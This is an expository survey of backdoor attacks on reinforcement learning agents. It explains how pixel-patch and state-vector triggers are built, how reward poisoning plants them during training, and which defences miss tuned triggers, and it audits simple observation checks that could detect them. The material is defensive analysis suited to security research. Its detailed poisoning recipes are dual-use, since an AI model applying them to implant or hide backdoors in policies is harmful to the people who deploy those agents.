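# Trigger design for backdoored reinforcement learning agents: pixel patches, control-state changes and naturally occurring states

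## Triggers, observations and the checks applied to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its situation, and chooses an action. The environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulator or a real room with a robot in it, then moves on by one step and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action, or a probability distribution over actions if they are continuous quantities such as motor torques.

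A backdoored policy is one that somebody has deliberately trained to have a second behaviour. It performs its task about as well as any other policy until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its observation. Then it takes an action of the attacker's choosing, the target action. The risk arises because people download trained networks, pay others to do the training, or train in simulators that strangers wrote. A trigger may be a grey square in the corner of a game screen, an impossible speed in a list of sensor readings, or an unusual arrangement of ordinary objects. The choice of trigger affects how readily the network learns the backdoor and whether somebody watching only the observations could notice something wrong.

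### How a backdoor gets into a policy

Training starts with a network with random weights. As the agent acts, the training algorithm records each observation, action and reward, then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by learning to predict how much reward will follow a given observation. An action's advantage is the difference between the reward that followed it and the critic's prediction. Most of the backdoor experiments use algorithms of this kind, mainly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and a training run commonly takes millions of steps. The return is the total reward over one episode, from the start of a game to its end.

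An attacker with access to this loop needs to change only a small share of the steps. In those steps, the attacker inserts the trigger into the observation and sets the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) explains that the penalty matters because, if every action were rewarded when the trigger was present, the critic would learn to expect high reward there and no action would have an advantage over the rest.

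Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, treated the backdoor as a second task for the agent to learn alongside the first. They typically ran eight ordinary copies of an environment in parallel with two triggered copies, which gave a different reward. In the Daze attack of Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), described in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker's simulator executes random actions for several steps if the agent ignores the target action in a triggered observation. This lowers the agent's ordinary reward without the attacker changing how reward is assigned. In every version, the target action leads to more reward than the alternatives whenever the trigger is present, so the agent learns to take it during training.

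Write π for a clean policy, π′ for the backdoored one, and δ for the trigger function, the rule that turns a clean observation s into a triggered one δ(s). Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, put the intended outcome in two lines, which in this notation read:

π′(· | s) ≈ π(· | s)

π′(· | δ(s)) ≈ π\*(· | δ(s))

Here π\* is the behaviour the attacker wants. Triggers can be instant, meaning complete within one observation, or sequential, such as a series of moves by an opponent. Patches on a screen and altered sensor values are normally instant.

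### The trigger function for images and for vectors

For an image, δ works like a stencil. The attacker fixes a mask λ, which marks the pixels to alter, and a pattern Δ, which holds the new shades:

δ(s)ᵢⱼ = (1 − λᵢⱼ) · sᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. For a state vector the attacker picks a set J of positions and a value vⱼ for each. This is the form that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, use:

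δ(s)ⱼ = vⱼ if j is in J, and sⱼ otherwise

This is mathematically the same as the stencil, with a mask of zeros and ones. A few triggers alter the whole observation instead. In one experiment, Ashcraft and Karra gave an agent the memory contents of the Atari game Boxing as its observation, and their trigger multiplied every number by ten, modulo 255.

The formulas may coincide, but the observations they act on are very different. An agent that plays Atari games commonly receives the four most recent frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, which makes 4 × 7,056 = 28,224 numbers. CartPole, the classic exercise in which a cart must balance a pole, gives the agent four: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. Hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, gives eleven: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints,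 and six velocities. (PyBullet, another simulator that appears in this literature, has a Hopper of its own with a different state vector, so two results "on Hopper" need not concern the same observation.)

A 3×3 patch occupies 9 of the 28,224 numbers in the policy's input, or 0.03%. Overwriting one entry changes a quarter of a CartPole observation and an eleventh of a Hopper observation. Replacing a velocity reading with a constant also removes information the policy needs, while a patch over an empty corner of the screen does not.

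### Patterns the environment can and cannot produce

Ashcraft and Karra distinguished between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers, a distinction that much of the later discussion relies on. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that the unmodified environment can produce. An out-of-distribution trigger, which they call a "simple" trigger, is a pattern that the policy can take as input but that the unmodified environment cannot produce. They give the example of the game Breakout described by a short vector. The ball having one particular position, speed and direction would be an in-distribution trigger, because ordinary play can produce it. Greying out a corner of the screen would be an out-of-distribution trigger.

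According to *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), an attacker has to alter the sensor's output before it reaches the network to activate an out-of-distribution trigger. An in-distribution trigger needs no such access, since the attacker can arrange things in front of the sensor.

Not every author draws this distinction. *PNAct* (2025) describes triggers in general as anomalous elements added to the state, and its examples include both a coloured patch in an image and a red sports car in a video. Under the Ω definition these are different kinds of trigger, because a roadside camera can film a red sports car that nobody put there as a trigger. Rathbun and colleagues require that no triggered observation coincide with any normal one. They keep this assumption throughout their proofs, and it rules out in-distribution triggers.

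An observation can belong to Ω and still occur only once in ten million steps. A policy also visits only part of Ω. A competent CartPole policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so a record of its observations will contain few large angles, even though a less competent policy would often reach them. A check fitted to that record could well flag an in-distribution trigger as anomalous. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detection methods typically look for anomalies. This is plausible, but they ran no detector, and the difficulty must depend on how rare the pattern is in the defender's record.

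### Three meanings of "stealth"

Papers on backdoors regularly call their attacks stealthy, and the word covers three separate properties.

Stealth most often means that the backdoored policy earns as much as a clean one when no trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues define it as a small expected value of |V′(s) − V(s)|, where V′(s) and V(s) are the expected returns of the backdoored and clean policies from state s in the normal environment. *SleeperNets* (2024) likewise scores attacks on return and on attack success.

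"Stealthy" can also mean that the attacker tampered with few training samples. Kiourti and colleagues ask the attacker to poison as few states as possible. Rathbun and colleagues define stealth by the return but also describe lower poisoning rates as stealthier. The word can also mean that the triggered observation looks clean. *BACKDOORL* (2021), which studies competing agents, uses the word for both few poisoned samples and clean-looking observations. In that paper, a higher poisoning rate makes the attack less stealthy, and so does a longer trigger, because a person watching would see it.

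Each property matters to a different person. A user who tries out a finished policy sees its clean return. The number of poisoned samples matters to whoever inspects the training data, but does not help a user who receives only the network. Whether triggered observations look clean matters to someone monitoring the agent while it runs. An attack can do perfectly on one of these measures and fail completely on another, because the clean return is by definition measured without the trigger and so cannot show how triggered observations look.

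Much of the published evidence covers only the clean return. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors across eleven tasks, supports its claim of stealth by comparing clean and backdoored policies on the states they visit over 10,000 steps, their neuron activations, and animations of the agents at work. Because the backdoor is inactive in all three comparisons, they suggest that the policies behave normally when left alone. They don't show what a monitor would see once the attacker acts, for example when one of the study's CartPole triggers sets the cart's velocity to 100.

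*TooBadRL* shows the same gap between aim and measurement. Li and colleagues say that a trigger should change normal observations only slightly, so that human checks and standard defences miss it. But their formal problem maximises attack success subject only to a limit on the loss of clean value, and it does not include the size of the change to the observation. The optimisation keeps the trigger within the environment's bounds, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping it close to the original observation.

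A backdoored policy can earn the same return as a clean one and still behave differently. Yu and colleagues found that the action probabilities of backdoored policies drift away from those of clean ones even on observations without a trigger.

### Measures of learning, and why they do not convert

To say that a policy learned one trigger more easily than another, one needs a measure, and the literature has at least four.

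The most direct measure of training effort is the number of frames (observations) needed. Ashcraft and Karra report 21 million frames for a Boxing agent whose input was the game's memory, 25 million for one whose input was the screen, and 40 million for a grid world with an in-distribution trigger. The last figure does not show how much extra training an in-distribution trigger needs, because each total includes the frames the agent needed to learn the game itself, and the games, networks and share of triggered environments all differed.

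Convergence rate is the share of training runs that reach a stated threshold. In the grid world LavaWorld, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues paused training every 100,000 frames and tested the agent on 100 episodes. They stopped a backdoored run once it passed 98% success on the clean task and 95% on the triggered one, or after 5 million frames if it had not. This rule largely determines the final success rates in advance. Their backdoored models score about 98% on both tasks, but the analysis concentrates on models that learned the intended behaviour, and many runs in the wider study never converged. Convergence rate is therefore more useful for comparing triggers than the success rates of the converged runs.

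Attack success rate at a fixed budget avoids this problem but has others. *SleeperNets* puts the trigger into every observation of a normal episode and computes the probability that the policy picks the target action. An exact match is unrealistic with continuous actions, so researchers set a tolerance. *UNIDOOR* requires the action to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 from the target, while Rathbun and colleagues allow each component to be off by 0.2. A policy could therefore pass the second test but fail the first. The rate also counts matches that occur by chance. CartPole has only two actions, so a policy that ignored the trigger would still score around 50%.

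Success rates also depend on much besides the trigger, including the rule for rewriting rewards and the optimiser. On PyBullet's Hopper, Ma and colleagues kept the triggers the same and changed the reward rule. With one rule the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, but the normalised clean return was 0.442. With another, success fell to 11.0% and the clean return was 0.980. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, added backdoors to agents that had already finished training. In the robotic tasks, with the trigger unchanged, average success rose from 0.178 to 0.326 when they used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions robust to small changes in the weights.

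The attacker chooses the poisoning rate, the share of training observations that carry the trigger, so it is only an indirect measure of learning. A trigger that works at a low rate is presumably easy to learn, provided the runs are comparable, which they seldom are. Ashcraft and Karra often succeeded with 10–20% triggered data. Rathbun and colleagues used 1% in MuJoCo and 0.3% in Atari. Kiourti and colleagues succeeded with 0.025% of 80 million training states, or 20,000 triggered examples. By comparison, two triggered environments out of ten over 21 million frames produce about 4.2 million. A percentage alone omits the absolute number, and it remains a separate question whether the number or the share has more effect on what the network learns.

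### Simple checks on the observations

A defender who has a record of clean observations may want to test each new observation before the policy acts on it. The simplest tests do not require access to the network.

A range test stores the smallest and largest clean value of each entry and raises an alarm if, for any j,

sⱼ < minⱼ or sⱼ > maxⱼ

The limits can also come from the environment's documentation, which is a poor substitute. CartPole's documented range for the cart's position extends to ±4.8, although the episode ends once the cart passes ±2.4. The cart's velocity has no documented limit.

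A per-entry z-score measures how unusual a value is relative to the normal spread of that entry:

zⱼ = (sⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of entry j in the clean record. A common threshold is |zⱼ| > 3. If the values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of clean ones exceed it, which is tolerable for Hopper's eleven entries. Over 7,056 pixels the same threshold would flag about 19 pixels in every clean frame, so a defender who checks images has to set it much higher.

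Both tests look at one entry at a time. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the entries vary together:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here μ is the vector of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together. Suppose two entries have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, D is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is two above and the other two below, each z-score still has size 2 and passes, but D is about 8.9 because the two entries normally rise together.

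The test requires estimating and inverting Σ, which has 66 distinct entries for Hopper and about 24.9 million for a single Atari frame. If a pixel never changes in the clean record, Σ cannot be inverted. One usual fix, adding a small constant to the diagonal, makes the test extremely sensitive to any change in that pixel, whereas the other, a pseudo-inverse, makes the test ignore the pixel because it drops every direction without variance. Subspace projection, a defence that keeps only the directions along which clean observations vary, drops the same directions by design.

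Consistency tests use known relationships between the observed numbers. Some compare entries within one observation. In the Pendulum task, the agent receives the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. One of the *UNIDOOR* triggers sets the sine to −1. That value is within the normal range, but it is possible only when the cosine is 0. If the trigger is applied when the pendulum is upright, the cosine is 1 and the squares add up to 2, which is impossible for any angle.

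Other consistency tests compare successive steps. CartPole's simulator advances by 0.02 seconds at a time and moves the cart accordingly:

xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = 0.02 · vₜ

A reported velocity should match the next change of position, so one that doesn't is wrong even if its size is ordinary. Atari frame stacks allow a similar check, because three of the four frames in each stack should be exact copies of frames in the previous stack. If a patch is stamped only on the newest frame of a finished stack, that frame won't match the clean copy in the next stack.

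### A patch and a velocity compared

A check on average brightness cannot detect a 3×3 patch in the corner of an 84×84 frame. The patch changes 9 of 7,056 pixels. If shades run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it shifts the frame's mean by at most 9/7,056, or about 0.0013. A brick in Breakout covers roughly ten pixels at this resolution, so ordinary play shifts the mean by a comparable amount whenever the ball knocks one out.

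A per-pixel test may catch the same patch even though it is small enough to pass the brightness check. The result depends on how those nine pixels vary in clean frames of that game. If the corner is always black, their minimum and maximum are both 0, and any other shade fails the range test. The z-score would divide by zero, so in practice the defender puts a small floor under σⱼ, and the patch's z-score is then huge. If the corner shows a changing game score or moving scenery, the patch may fall within the pixels' normal range.

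The cart velocity of 100 is a simpler case. One push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a cart that started near rest would not quite reach 100 even if the agent pushed the same way throughout, and it would leave the track long before then. Any range test with limits taken from clean episodes rejects the value. If the recorded velocities have a standard deviation of 0.5, the z-score is around 200. The value also fails the comparison of successive steps, since a cart at that velocity would move 2 units in a single step, most of the way from the centre of the track to its end. Only a range test using CartPole's documented limits would accept it.

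## A grey patch in Atari frames

The 3×3 patch comes from TrojDRL, an attack by Kiourti and colleagues, who believed it produced the first training-time backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. Their 2019 preprint covers six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. A revised version from 2020 drops Pong and gives more numbers for the other five. Later attacks needed fewer poisoned examples, but TrojDRL remains a common baseline. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a newer attack with it in seven environments. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks on six Atari games, and one of the attacks still uses a white pixel in the corner of the screen.

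### How TrojDRL poisons training

The trigger is a uniform grey square in the upper left corner of the newest frame. Kiourti and colleagues chose a shade that stands out against the background and a position that supposedly doesn't affect play. They also wanted a normally trained policy to score about the same with and without the patch, because otherwise a drop in score might only show that neural networks react badly to unusual inputs. The attacker has to write this patch into the agent's input, whereas *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses printable triggers for a real robot.

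Each agent trained on 80 million states. In the targeted attacks, which aim to make the agent take one particular action, 20,000 of these states (one in 4,000) carried the patch. Kiourti and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker runs the training and can override the agent's choices. In half of the poisoned states, the attacker executes the target action and sets the reward to +1. In the other half, the attacker executes a different action and sets the reward to −1. A weak attacker controls only the environment, so the agent chooses the action, and the attacker sets the reward to +1 if it is the target action and −1 if it isn't.

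In the untargeted attack, the attacker executes a random action in every poisoned state and always gives a reward of +1. The policy then learns to act roughly at random when the patch is present. This took between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game, 4 to 16 times as many as the targeted attack. That is probably because every action in a poisoned state earns the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy firmly toward any one of them.

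Poisoning 20,000 states, or 0.025% of the total, is enough when the attacker spreads them evenly over the whole of training and penalises every action except the target. In Breakout, the attack failed when all 20,000 came at the beginning of training, in the middle or at the end. It also failed when the attacker gave a reward of +1 for the target action but never gave −1 for the others. With a million poisoned states, 1.25% of the total, the agent did not learn to play Breakout at all.

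The fixed size of the attacker's rewards may also help in Atari, because Kiourti and colleagues scaled all rewards to between −1 and 1, so a bonus of +1 is as large as any reward from the game. *SleeperNets* calls this static reward poisoning and argues that it fails in some environments.

### What the patched policies did

One of the three measures Kiourti and colleagues used was the performance gap, the difference in score between a backdoored policy and a normal one. They plotted it over training for each game. The backdoored agents reached the normal level without the patch but scored poorly with it. In the test with the patch, it appeared in every state except the first few of each life, usually about two, because the agent needs to act correctly there to restart the game.

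For Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues also counted the states between a random moment and the agent's next lost life, with no patch present. The averages were 660 for the strong targeted attack, 621 for the weak one, 741 for the untargeted one and 613 for a normal agent. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which ranged from 364 to 549, and the attacker wants the backdoored agents to perform like a normal one when there is no patch.

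The second measure is the share of target actions, which other papers call the attack success rate. It was 99% to 100% in every game for the targeted attacks. The third, time to failure, is the number of consecutive patched states before the agent loses a life, again from a random starting point. Kiourti and colleagues gave averages for five games, along with the points the agent gained in that time. Pong, which has no lives to lose, is missing from these results.

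| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 states, 1 point | 27 states, 1 point | 32 states, 2 points | 822 states, 250 points |
| Qbert | 34 states, 70 points | 35 states, 658 points | 68 states, 965 points | 570 states, 7,890 points |
| Seaquest | 33 states, 10 points | 40 states, 7 points | 124 states, 32 points | 274 states, 220 points |
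| Space Invaders | 75 states, 2 points | 140 states, 13 points | 102 states, 50 points | 221 states, 161 points |
| Crazy Climber | 423 states, 0 points | 483 states, 0 points | 446 states, 0 points | 664 states, 13,870 points |

In Breakout the ball returns to the paddle about every 20 states, so an agent that lasts 24 states loses the ball almost immediately. The difference in survival times is much less convincing in Space Invaders, where agents under the strong attack lasted 75 states with a standard deviation of 94, and normal agents lasted 221 with a standard deviation of 257. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a skyscraper, agents shown the patch survived about two-thirds as long as normal ones but gained no points. Presumably they held on to the wall and stopped climbing. Time to failure does not measure most of this damage, since an agent can be useless for a long time without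 losing a life.

The weak attacker did nearly as well as the strong one on most of these measures. Controlling the agent's actions during training therefore seems more convenient than necessary for the attacker, at least in games with few actions, where an exploring agent will take the target action often enough by itself.

Two of the defences that Kiourti and colleagues considered, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poisoned samples in the training data by their effect on the network's internal activity. None of the defences checked incoming observations. The researchers set spectral signatures aside, partly because they saw no clear way to do the retraining it requires, but they did run activation clustering. With 0.025% of the data poisoned, the patched states did not form a cluster of their own. When the researchers raised the share to 10%, the patched states still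 fell inside one of the two clean clusters. The patched states separated only when the method looked for three clusters, which a defender would have had no reason to try.

The other defence, Neural Cleanse, does not need the training data. For each action, it searches for a small change to the input that makes the network choose that action. On the Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, the search returned a pattern close to the real patch. On the agent with an untargeted backdoor, it returned four different patterns, one per action, and none matched the patch.

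Detection would probably have been easier for a monitor with a record of clean frames than for any of these methods, at least in games where the corner keeps a constant shade. In those games, a range test flags the patch the first time it appears.

### Why so few examples are enough

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, starts with a layer of small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights that slides across the frame, multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. A common Atari design uses 8 × 8 filters that move four pixels at a time, so an 84 × 84 frame gives 20 × 20 = 400 positions. A 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the frame lies under the filter at only one position. If that 8 × 8 corner is otherwise always black, a filter's output there is the same in every clean frame and changes by the same amount whenever the patch appears.

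The patch is an unusually clean signal because it never moves or changes shade, and nothing in the game covers it. The change in a filter's output is the sum of its weights times the change in brightness, so a high-contrast patch produces a large change. The network's later layers, which turn the filters' outputs into actions, have separate weights for separate parts of the screen, so they can link the corner to the target action without much effect on how the agent responds to the ball or the enemies.

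The reward is also easy to learn from. An agent playing Breakout normally has to work out which of many earlier movements led to a point, but in a poisoned state, the reward for the target action comes immediately and depends only on the patch and the action. Although 20,000 is a tiny share of 80 million, it is a large number of examples for such a simple rule.

Spreading the poisoned states evenly probably also helps. Algorithms in this family update the network's weights after small batches of states, often a few hundred or fewer. With one poisoned state in every 4,000, nearly every poisoned state falls into its own batch, so the network gets close to 20,000 separate updates towards the backdoor. If the same states come in one block, they fill perhaps a few hundred batches. If that block comes early, tens of millions of clean states follow, and the network may lose the association.

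Kiourti and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their finding that patches smaller than 3×3 needed more poisoned states is consistent with it. Vyas and colleagues provide better support. They put backdoors into already trained Atari policies without using any training examples, by altering the weights along a chain of neurons, one in each layer, so that a pattern of bright pixels would activate the chain and push the policy to the target action. A detector for a fixed patch evidently takes up very little of a network, and training only has to form it in one of many possible places.

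### Boxing from pixels and from memory

All of this concerns images, and a backdoor might be easier or harder for a network to learn from a short vector. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) came closest to a direct comparison in an experiment with the game Boxing. One of their agents received the screen, reduced to 48 × 48 grey pixels, and its trigger was a greyed-out top left corner. The other received the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and its trigger multiplied every byte by 10, modulo 255. A byte of 30 becomes 300, and subtracting 255 leaves 45.

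When the trigger was present, the reward changed sign, so the agent learned to lose rather than to take a single target action. A Boxing score is the agent's points for punches minus the opponent's.

| Agent's input | Trigger | Training frames | Clean score | Triggered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Greyed corner | 25 million | 52 | −60 |
| Memory | Every byte × 10, modulo 255 | 21 million | 52 | −66 |

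The memory agent needed 16% fewer frames and lost by slightly more, but these results don't establish that backdoors are easier to learn in vectors. The image agent's network had three convolutional layers, while the memory agent's had two fully connected layers of 512 units each. Without a clean agent of each kind for comparison, we also can't subtract the frames spent learning Boxing itself. Ashcraft and Karra reported only one agent per input, and a gap of four million frames could easily come from the random starting weights.

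The triggers differed even more than the networks. The grey patch changes only one corner of the picture, so the image agent could still see both boxers. The multiplication leaves only the byte values 0, 85 and 170 unchanged, which gives the network a strong signal from almost all of its input at once. It also destroys information, because bytes that differ by 51 become identical (5 and 56 both turn into 50). The strong signal should make the backdoor easier to learn, while the lost information should make it harder to play deliberately badly, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Setting a single byte to a fixed value would be a fairer match for a patch.

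The memory trigger is very easy to detect. Multiplication makes every byte a multiple of 5, and 128 bytes of ordinary game memory would almost never all be multiples of 5 at once. It also pushes any byte that stays constant in clean play out of its normal range, unless the byte holds one of those three values.

The Boxing agents also received far more poisoning than TrojDRL's, about 5 million triggered frames for the image agent. Much of the difference must come from the behaviour being trained, since an agent trained to lose a boxing match has to learn a second way of playing, while TrojDRL's agents had to learn only one action. Ashcraft and Karra also did not look for the smallest share of poisoned data that would work.

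### A tuned patch

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) kept the patch in *BadRL* but used an optimisation procedure to choose its position and shades. The procedure starts with a random pattern and adjusts it until the weight changes from training on patched states are as closely related as possible to those from training on clean states. They reasoned that clean training would then help preserve the backdoor, whereas it would gradually erase one that relied on an arbitrary patch. They describe the patterns as specific to each state, although their algorithm adds a single pattern to every state it poisons.

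The attacker also chooses when to attack, using a simulator to estimate how much future reward the agent would lose by taking the target action in a given state, and poisons only the states where the loss is greatest. In Breakout, keeping the paddle still loses no reward while the ball is far away, but loses a lot just before the ball arrives.

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL's patch in four games, at poisoning rates of 0.002% or 0.003%. The table shows clean return as a percentage of a normal agent's return.

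| Game | BadRL: attack success | BadRL: clean return | TrojDRL: attack success | TrojDRL: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 26.8% | 94.9% |
| Qbert | 100% | 93.9% | 35.3% | 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 99.2% | 15.9% | 95.5% |

Breakout has four actions, so 26.8% is roughly what an agent would score by choosing at random. At this budget, the Breakout policy learned almost nothing from the plain patch, although the patch still worked in Pong. The budget is about a tenth of the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues used to reach 99% to 100%, so the comparison shows how a plain patch performs when very few states are poisoned.

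Cui and colleagues also ran their attack without the tuning, to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the timing. This version used a randomly shaped patch, with its position and colour chosen by a simple search. In Breakout, with 0.003% of states poisoned, the untuned patch had a success rate of 4%, compared with 100% for the tuned patch. At 0.03%, close to TrojDRL's rate, the untuned patch reached 93%. At 0.3% it succeeded every time, but the agent's clean return fell to 0.2% of normal, compared with 24% for the tuned patch. Tuning therefore matters most when the attacker can poison very few states.

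The tuned patch was quick to learn, too. In Breakout its success rate averaged 76% after 10,000 training steps and 100% after 30,000, whereas TrojDRL's patch never got above 42% at any of the reported points up to 110,000. (A "step" here must be more than a single state, since 0.003% of 30,000 is less than one.)

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL against two defences. Neural Cleanse did not find the patch. The backdoor still worked after subspace projection, the method of *Provable Defense Against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. This tests whether a defence can remove the trigger. They did not measure whether a range test, a z-score or a Mahalanobis distance would raise an alarm.

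They attribute the second result to the tuned patch being a minimal change to the observation, but their optimisation target contains only the relation between the two sets of weight changes and has no term that keeps the patch small or faint. Their proof that such backdoors are possible also assumes that no patched state could occur in the clean game, which they justify with the example of a white patch. This assumption favours defenders, because observation checks are good at catching patterns that never occur in clean play.

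Timing the attack does leave fewer chances to catch it. In Breakout, the attacker patched 0.47% of the states in a test, about half TrojDRL's share. This would help against an inspector who checks only occasional frames. But a program that tests every frame has to flag only one patched frame to detect the attack, and patching fewer frames doesn't make each one look less unusual.

### A trigger in directions the policy hardly uses

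*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) describes SpecDRL, an attack that builds its trigger from the combinations of pixel changes to which the policy is least sensitive. Some combinations, such as those that move the ball, strongly affect the policy's choice of action, while others barely affect it. SpecDRL also poisons the time steps that most influence learning and adjusts the rewards so that the critic's predictions stay consistent with one another.

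The abstract reports near-100% attack success in 12 Atari games, faster learning of the backdoor and normal performance on the clean task. These results are for the full method, so they do not show how much the placement of the trigger contributes. The trigger can work in a part of the frame that initially has no effect on the policy's actions because training makes the policy sensitive to it. Kiourti and colleagues did something similar by hand when they chose a corner that did not affect play.

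The lay summary calls the attack hard to spot, but neither it nor the abstract mentions testing SpecDRL against an observation check. Placing the trigger where a clean policy has low sensitivity would not be enough to pass one. For example, a clean policy may not respond to a corner that is always black, but even a faint grey mark there would fail a test of whether each pixel is within its usual range.

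## One coordinate of a control state set to a fixed value

In a control task the observation is a short list of physical quantities, and an attacker can turn one of them into a trigger by overwriting it with a constant. Ma and colleagues used such triggers throughout their UNIDOOR study, which covers 53 backdoor designs on 11 tasks. In 31 of the designs, the policy should respond with a particular action when one entry of the state is set to a fixed value. The other 22 put two to four such backdoors into the same policy. Ma and colleagues appear to have picked the entries and values by hand, whereas Li and colleagues search for them by optimisation.

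This kind of backdoor can make a policy fail quickly. One CartPole policy balanced the pole for an average of 495 steps without a trigger. With a trigger present throughout, the pole fell after 10 or 11 steps, about a fifth of a second of simulated time.

### What the entries mean

The table shows eleven of the single-entry designs from four tasks. Entries are numbered from 0. The last column gives the values possible while an episode is running.

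| Task | Entry | Trigger value | Target action | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0: position of the cart | −4.8 | Push right | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| CartPole | 1: velocity of the cart | 100 | Push right | No declared limit |
| CartPole | 2: angle of the pole, in radians | −0.42 | Push left | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| CartPole | 3: angular velocity of the pole | −100 | Push left | No declared limit |
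| Acrobot | 0: cosine of the first link's angle | 1 | Torque of −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Acrobot | 1: sine of the first link's angle | 1 | No torque | −1 to 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 0: horizontal position | 1.5 | Do nothing | −1 to 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 4: tilt, in radians | 3.14 (upside down) | Fire main engine | −2π to 2π |
| Lunar Lander | 6: left leg touching the ground | 0 (no) | Fire right orientation engine | 0 or 1 |
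| MountainCar | 0: position of the car | −0.07 | Don't accelerate | −1.2 to 0.6 |
| MountainCar | 1: velocity of the car | 0.07 | Accelerate right | −0.07 to 0.07 |

### An audit with the simple checks

The first CartPole trigger puts the cart exactly at its declared limit, twice as far from the centre as it can get during an episode. The pole's declared limit is 24°, but an episode ends once the pole leans more than 12°, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of the documentation for the standard version of these tasks. A range test with limits from clean episodes therefore rejects all four CartPole triggers. A test with the declared limits accepts the position and rejects the angle only because 24°, which is 0.419 radians, was rounded up to 0.42 in the trigger.

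Lunar Lander's trigger position of 1.5 is a similar case. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page lists a position range of ±2.5, but the episode ends once the lander is 1 unit from the centre. The lander can physically reach a tilt of 3.14, but a policy that lands well will hardly ever turn it upside down, so limits taken from that policy's episodes should exclude 3.14 too.

In Acrobot, the agent applies torque at the joint of a two-link chain to swing its free end above a certain height. The trigger sets the sine of the first link's angle to 1, the value it has when the link is horizontal. Any policy that swings the chain up will probably produce values close to 1, so a range test does not detect the trigger. But as with the Pendulum trigger that sets the sine to −1, the squares of the sine and cosine no longer add up to 1, unless the cosine is 0 because the link is already horizontal.

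Setting the cosine to 1 is harder to notice early in an episode than later, when the chain is swinging. The chain starts within 0.1 radians of hanging straight down, according to the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* page, so the cosine is already at least 0.995. The trigger raises it by at most 0.005, and the squares of the sine and cosine still add up to no more than 1.01.

In MountainCar, the agent observes only the position and velocity of an underpowered car, which has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb the hill on the right. The trigger sets the position to −0.07. Every successful car passes this point on its way up the hill, so a range test or z-score won't catch the trigger. Comparing successive steps usually will, because the car moves at most 0.07 per step. If the car was at −0.5 one step earlier, a reading of −0.07 implies a jump of 0.43. However,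 the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page gives −0.07 as the lower limit of the velocity, so Ma and colleagues may have meant to set the velocity instead.

A clean car never reaches the trigger velocity of 0.07 while driving right, although the value looks just as ordinary. Its highest possible speed is about 0.062, calculated from the equations of motion on Gym's *Mountain Car* page for a car that starts at rest at the far left end of the track and accelerates right all the way. The trigger therefore falls outside limits taken from clean episodes but within the declared limits.

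A range test fitted to good clean episodes rejects seven of the eleven designs, and consistency tests catch three more in most states. The remaining design uses Lunar Lander's leg contact.

### A trigger that is nearly always present

The leg-contact entry is 0 whenever the left leg is off the ground, as it is from the start of an episode until the lander touches down. Setting it to 0 during flight therefore leaves the observation unchanged, so no check on observations can detect the trigger and no policy can respond to it. When δ(s) = s, the policy cannot take its normal action in s and the target action in δ(s).

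This trigger changes the state only after touchdown. During flight, poisoning with it just means that the attacker sometimes rewards the agent for firing its right orientation engine. If both legs are on the ground, clearing the left flag produces the pattern of a lander standing on its right leg alone, which also occurs in normal landings.

Ma and colleagues report no separate result for this design. Their four single-entry designs in Lunar Lander average 91.3% attack success and a clean return of 0.960, where 1 is good normal performance. Even if the other three designs succeeded every time, this one must have succeeded at least 65% of the time, with a clean return of at least 0.84.

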